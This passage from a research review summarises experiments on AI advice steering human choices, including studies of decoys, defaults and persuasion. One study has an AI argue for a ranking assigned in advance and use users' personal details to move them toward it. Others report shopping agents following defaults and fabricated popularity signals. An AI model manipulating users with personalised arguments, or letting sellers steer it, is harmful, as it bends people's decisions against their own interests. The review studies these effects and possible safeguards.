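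When the AI named the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who saw its suggestion right away followed it, compared with 48% of those who faced an obstacle first. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people with no AI got the same questions right. Across all questions, the share of right answers was about the same with immediate suggestions (56%) as with the obstacles (57%). People facing obstacles must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by a rough estimate of five percentage points (67% instead of 72%). The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than waiting.

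Later evidence suggests that forming a view first gives only partial protection. The Korean savers had built their own portfolios before they saw the AI's, yet the pass-through was still 37%. Deciding first also takes more work when making a plan than when reading an X-ray. Few people would want to plan a whole holiday before seeing an AI's itinerary, but they could write down their budget and the three places they most want to see.

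### Evidence or questions in place of an answer

An AI can also help people judge the evidence without recommending anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) calls this "hypothesis-driven" support. In its experiment, 290 British participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI. Others got a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, either alone or with extra material. The hypothesis-driven group could instead explore the evidence and its uncertainties.

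Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes did. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A lower *c* means a person accepts themes on weaker evidence.

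Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For someone of moderate ability who starts at the study's baseline of 1.16, a drop of 0.34 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 9%. Nearly doubling the false alarm rate is serious if a false alarm means accusing an innocent person, and a company that checked only overall accuracy could miss the increase. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different.

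The lower threshold may not have been an error. People with no AI were very reluctant to say yes, so a lower threshold would have been an improvement if real and false themes were equally common and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. The advantage of the hypothesis-driven version is also uncertain. It lowered *c* by 0.09, while a recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, but both the 0.09 drop and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The clearest drawback of the hypothesis-driven version is that people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

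*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British research organisation the Behavioural Insights Team, compared an AI assistant that gives answers with one that only asks questions. The team gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of problems that often trigger known biases. One group had no AI. Two other groups had to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini before responding. One version gave advice freely, while the other was instructed to help people reflect without telling them the answer.

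| | No AI | AI gave advice | AI asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people who kept a worse meeting room because they had already paid for it | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Extra people who switched to a less reliable route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Change in the median estimate of daily US births caused by a random number | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
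| Drop in the share choosing a cheap subscription when the menu gained a dominated option | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Finished the survey | 94% | 70% | 65% |

Advice greatly reduced the first three biases, while the changes with questions could all be due to chance. An assistant that withholds a good answer may leave people to make a mistake it could have prevented. In a fourth group, where people could ignore the assistant or click to consult it, the random number's effect fell to about 10,000, and 83% finished. The benefits of advice didn't clearly carry over to similar problems that people later solved without AI.

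Many people gave up when they had to use the assistant, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this could shrink or reverse some of the results. The trial also doesn't measure a steering effect, because everyone with the same version of the problem got broadly the same advice.

The subscription problem shows how AI advice can make a bias worse. People could choose online access for $59 or print and online access for $125. Half also saw a third option, print alone for $125, which offered less than the bundle for the same price. Without AI, adding this option reduced the share choosing online access alone from about 78% to 68%, apparently because some people picked print alone. With AI advice, the share fell from about 85% to 55%. The assistant recognised print alone as a decoy, then recommended the bundle because it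 was clearly better than the decoy. A shop could therefore steer customers by changing the menu that their AI adviser reads.

### Arguments that use personal details

An AI can also strengthen its recommendation by explaining why a plan suits the person it is advising. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Each investor then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible rankings. That ranking was assigned in advance, regardless of the investor's own. After the discussion, the investors ranked the companies again.

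For half of the participants, the AI used details such as their age, job, income and values, and was told to link every reply to at least one fact about their life. For example, it might tell a 58-year-old teacher why steady earnings matter to someone close to retirement. The evidence, recommended ranking and order of arguments were the same for both halves.

Using personal details raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Those shares include changes in any direction, but the researchers also measured how far each person's ranking was from the AI's. With personal details, people closed about 56% of the initial distance on average (1.48 out of 2.63), compared with 37% without them (0.98 out of 2.67). The AI's ranking was unrelated to people's own views, so people who ignored it would on average have moved no closer to it, which makes these percentages much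 like pass-through.

Personalised arguments didn't significantly change any of seven ratings of the AI, including how trustworthy, intelligent and likeable people found it. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss the increase in steering. People who got these arguments did feel more influenced, at 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. They gave this rating afterwards, so they may have been describing a change they had noticed in themselves.

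The AI also matched its tone to some people's personalities, for instance by using exclamation marks with extroverts, but this had no reliable effect on how far they moved towards its ranking. A general written explanation had no clear effect on the Korean savers either, so an argument's relevance to the person may matter more than its style or whether one is given at all.

Personal details may have changed how people ranked the companies more than how they would actually invest. Participants also said how likely they would be to invest in each company, and those answers moved towards the AI's view by almost exactly the same amount with personal details as without.

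### Letting another AI choose

Someone who expects a shop or a planner to steer them could have their own AI agent choose instead, but that helps only if the agent is harder to steer than they are. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) compared people with eight language models on a task where they tried to pick the most valuable of several baskets of prizes and lost points for looking at a basket's contents.

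Making one basket the default raised people's chance of choosing it from 51% to 88%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default almost every time. When a message suggested a basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time, while the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time. Suggestions made after a first choice had mixed effects, and two models accepted them less often than people did. Following the default was a good strategy in this game because the default basket contained the most prizes. It raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and most models earned slightly more.

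These models are old, but the published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Nudges generally affected models more than people, and led the models to both better and worse results. Some recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were only as sensitive as people, but they were inconsistent and the extra reasoning took a lot of computation.

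In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models as shoppers in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. Agents bought the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning turned off and 86% of the time with it set to high. Each product was the default for half of the agents, so making a product the default instead of its rival raised its share by 84 percentage points without reasoning (92 minus 8) and 72 points with high reasoning (86 minus 14). The average effect on people in the experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled was 27 points, although the tasks were different.

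Reasoning reduced the default's influence on some models much more than on others. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with it, so the default no longer had any detectable influence. But when the shop indicated that other customers preferred a product, reasoning raised the average share of agents buying it from 96% to 98%. Following other customers can be sensible because their preferences may be evidence of quality, but a dishonest shop could easily invent those preferences.

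Neither experiment shows how often agents choose an option they could tell was worse. Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered a direct test in *Agentic Marketing*, but the registration lists no results. People and AI models would choose between two lotteries at a time while preselection or another marketing technique promoted the dominated one.

### Which changes reduced steering

Requiring an active choice and adding a few seconds to decide reduced steering most clearly, but the evidence for both comes from research on defaults, and neither removes the influence of an argument. AI shoppers were also less likely to keep a default when they reasoned more. People who had to decide before seeing advice, wait for it or click to see it were less likely to follow bad advice, but they also seem to have made less use of good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. These obstacles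 are more worthwhile when the AI is often wrong or is used to sell something.

When the AI asked questions instead of giving advice, people remained about as biased as they were without AI, so the change mainly reduced their use of good advice. Disclosing a default's purpose and matching the AI's tone to the user both had little or no effect. Personal details strengthened the recommendation, and defaults often had more influence when people handed the choice to an AI agent. Offering evidence without a recommendation leaves people no recommendation to follow, but it took longer and didn't make them more accurate. None of these experiments tested a safeguard against a personalised argument for a clearly worse plan.
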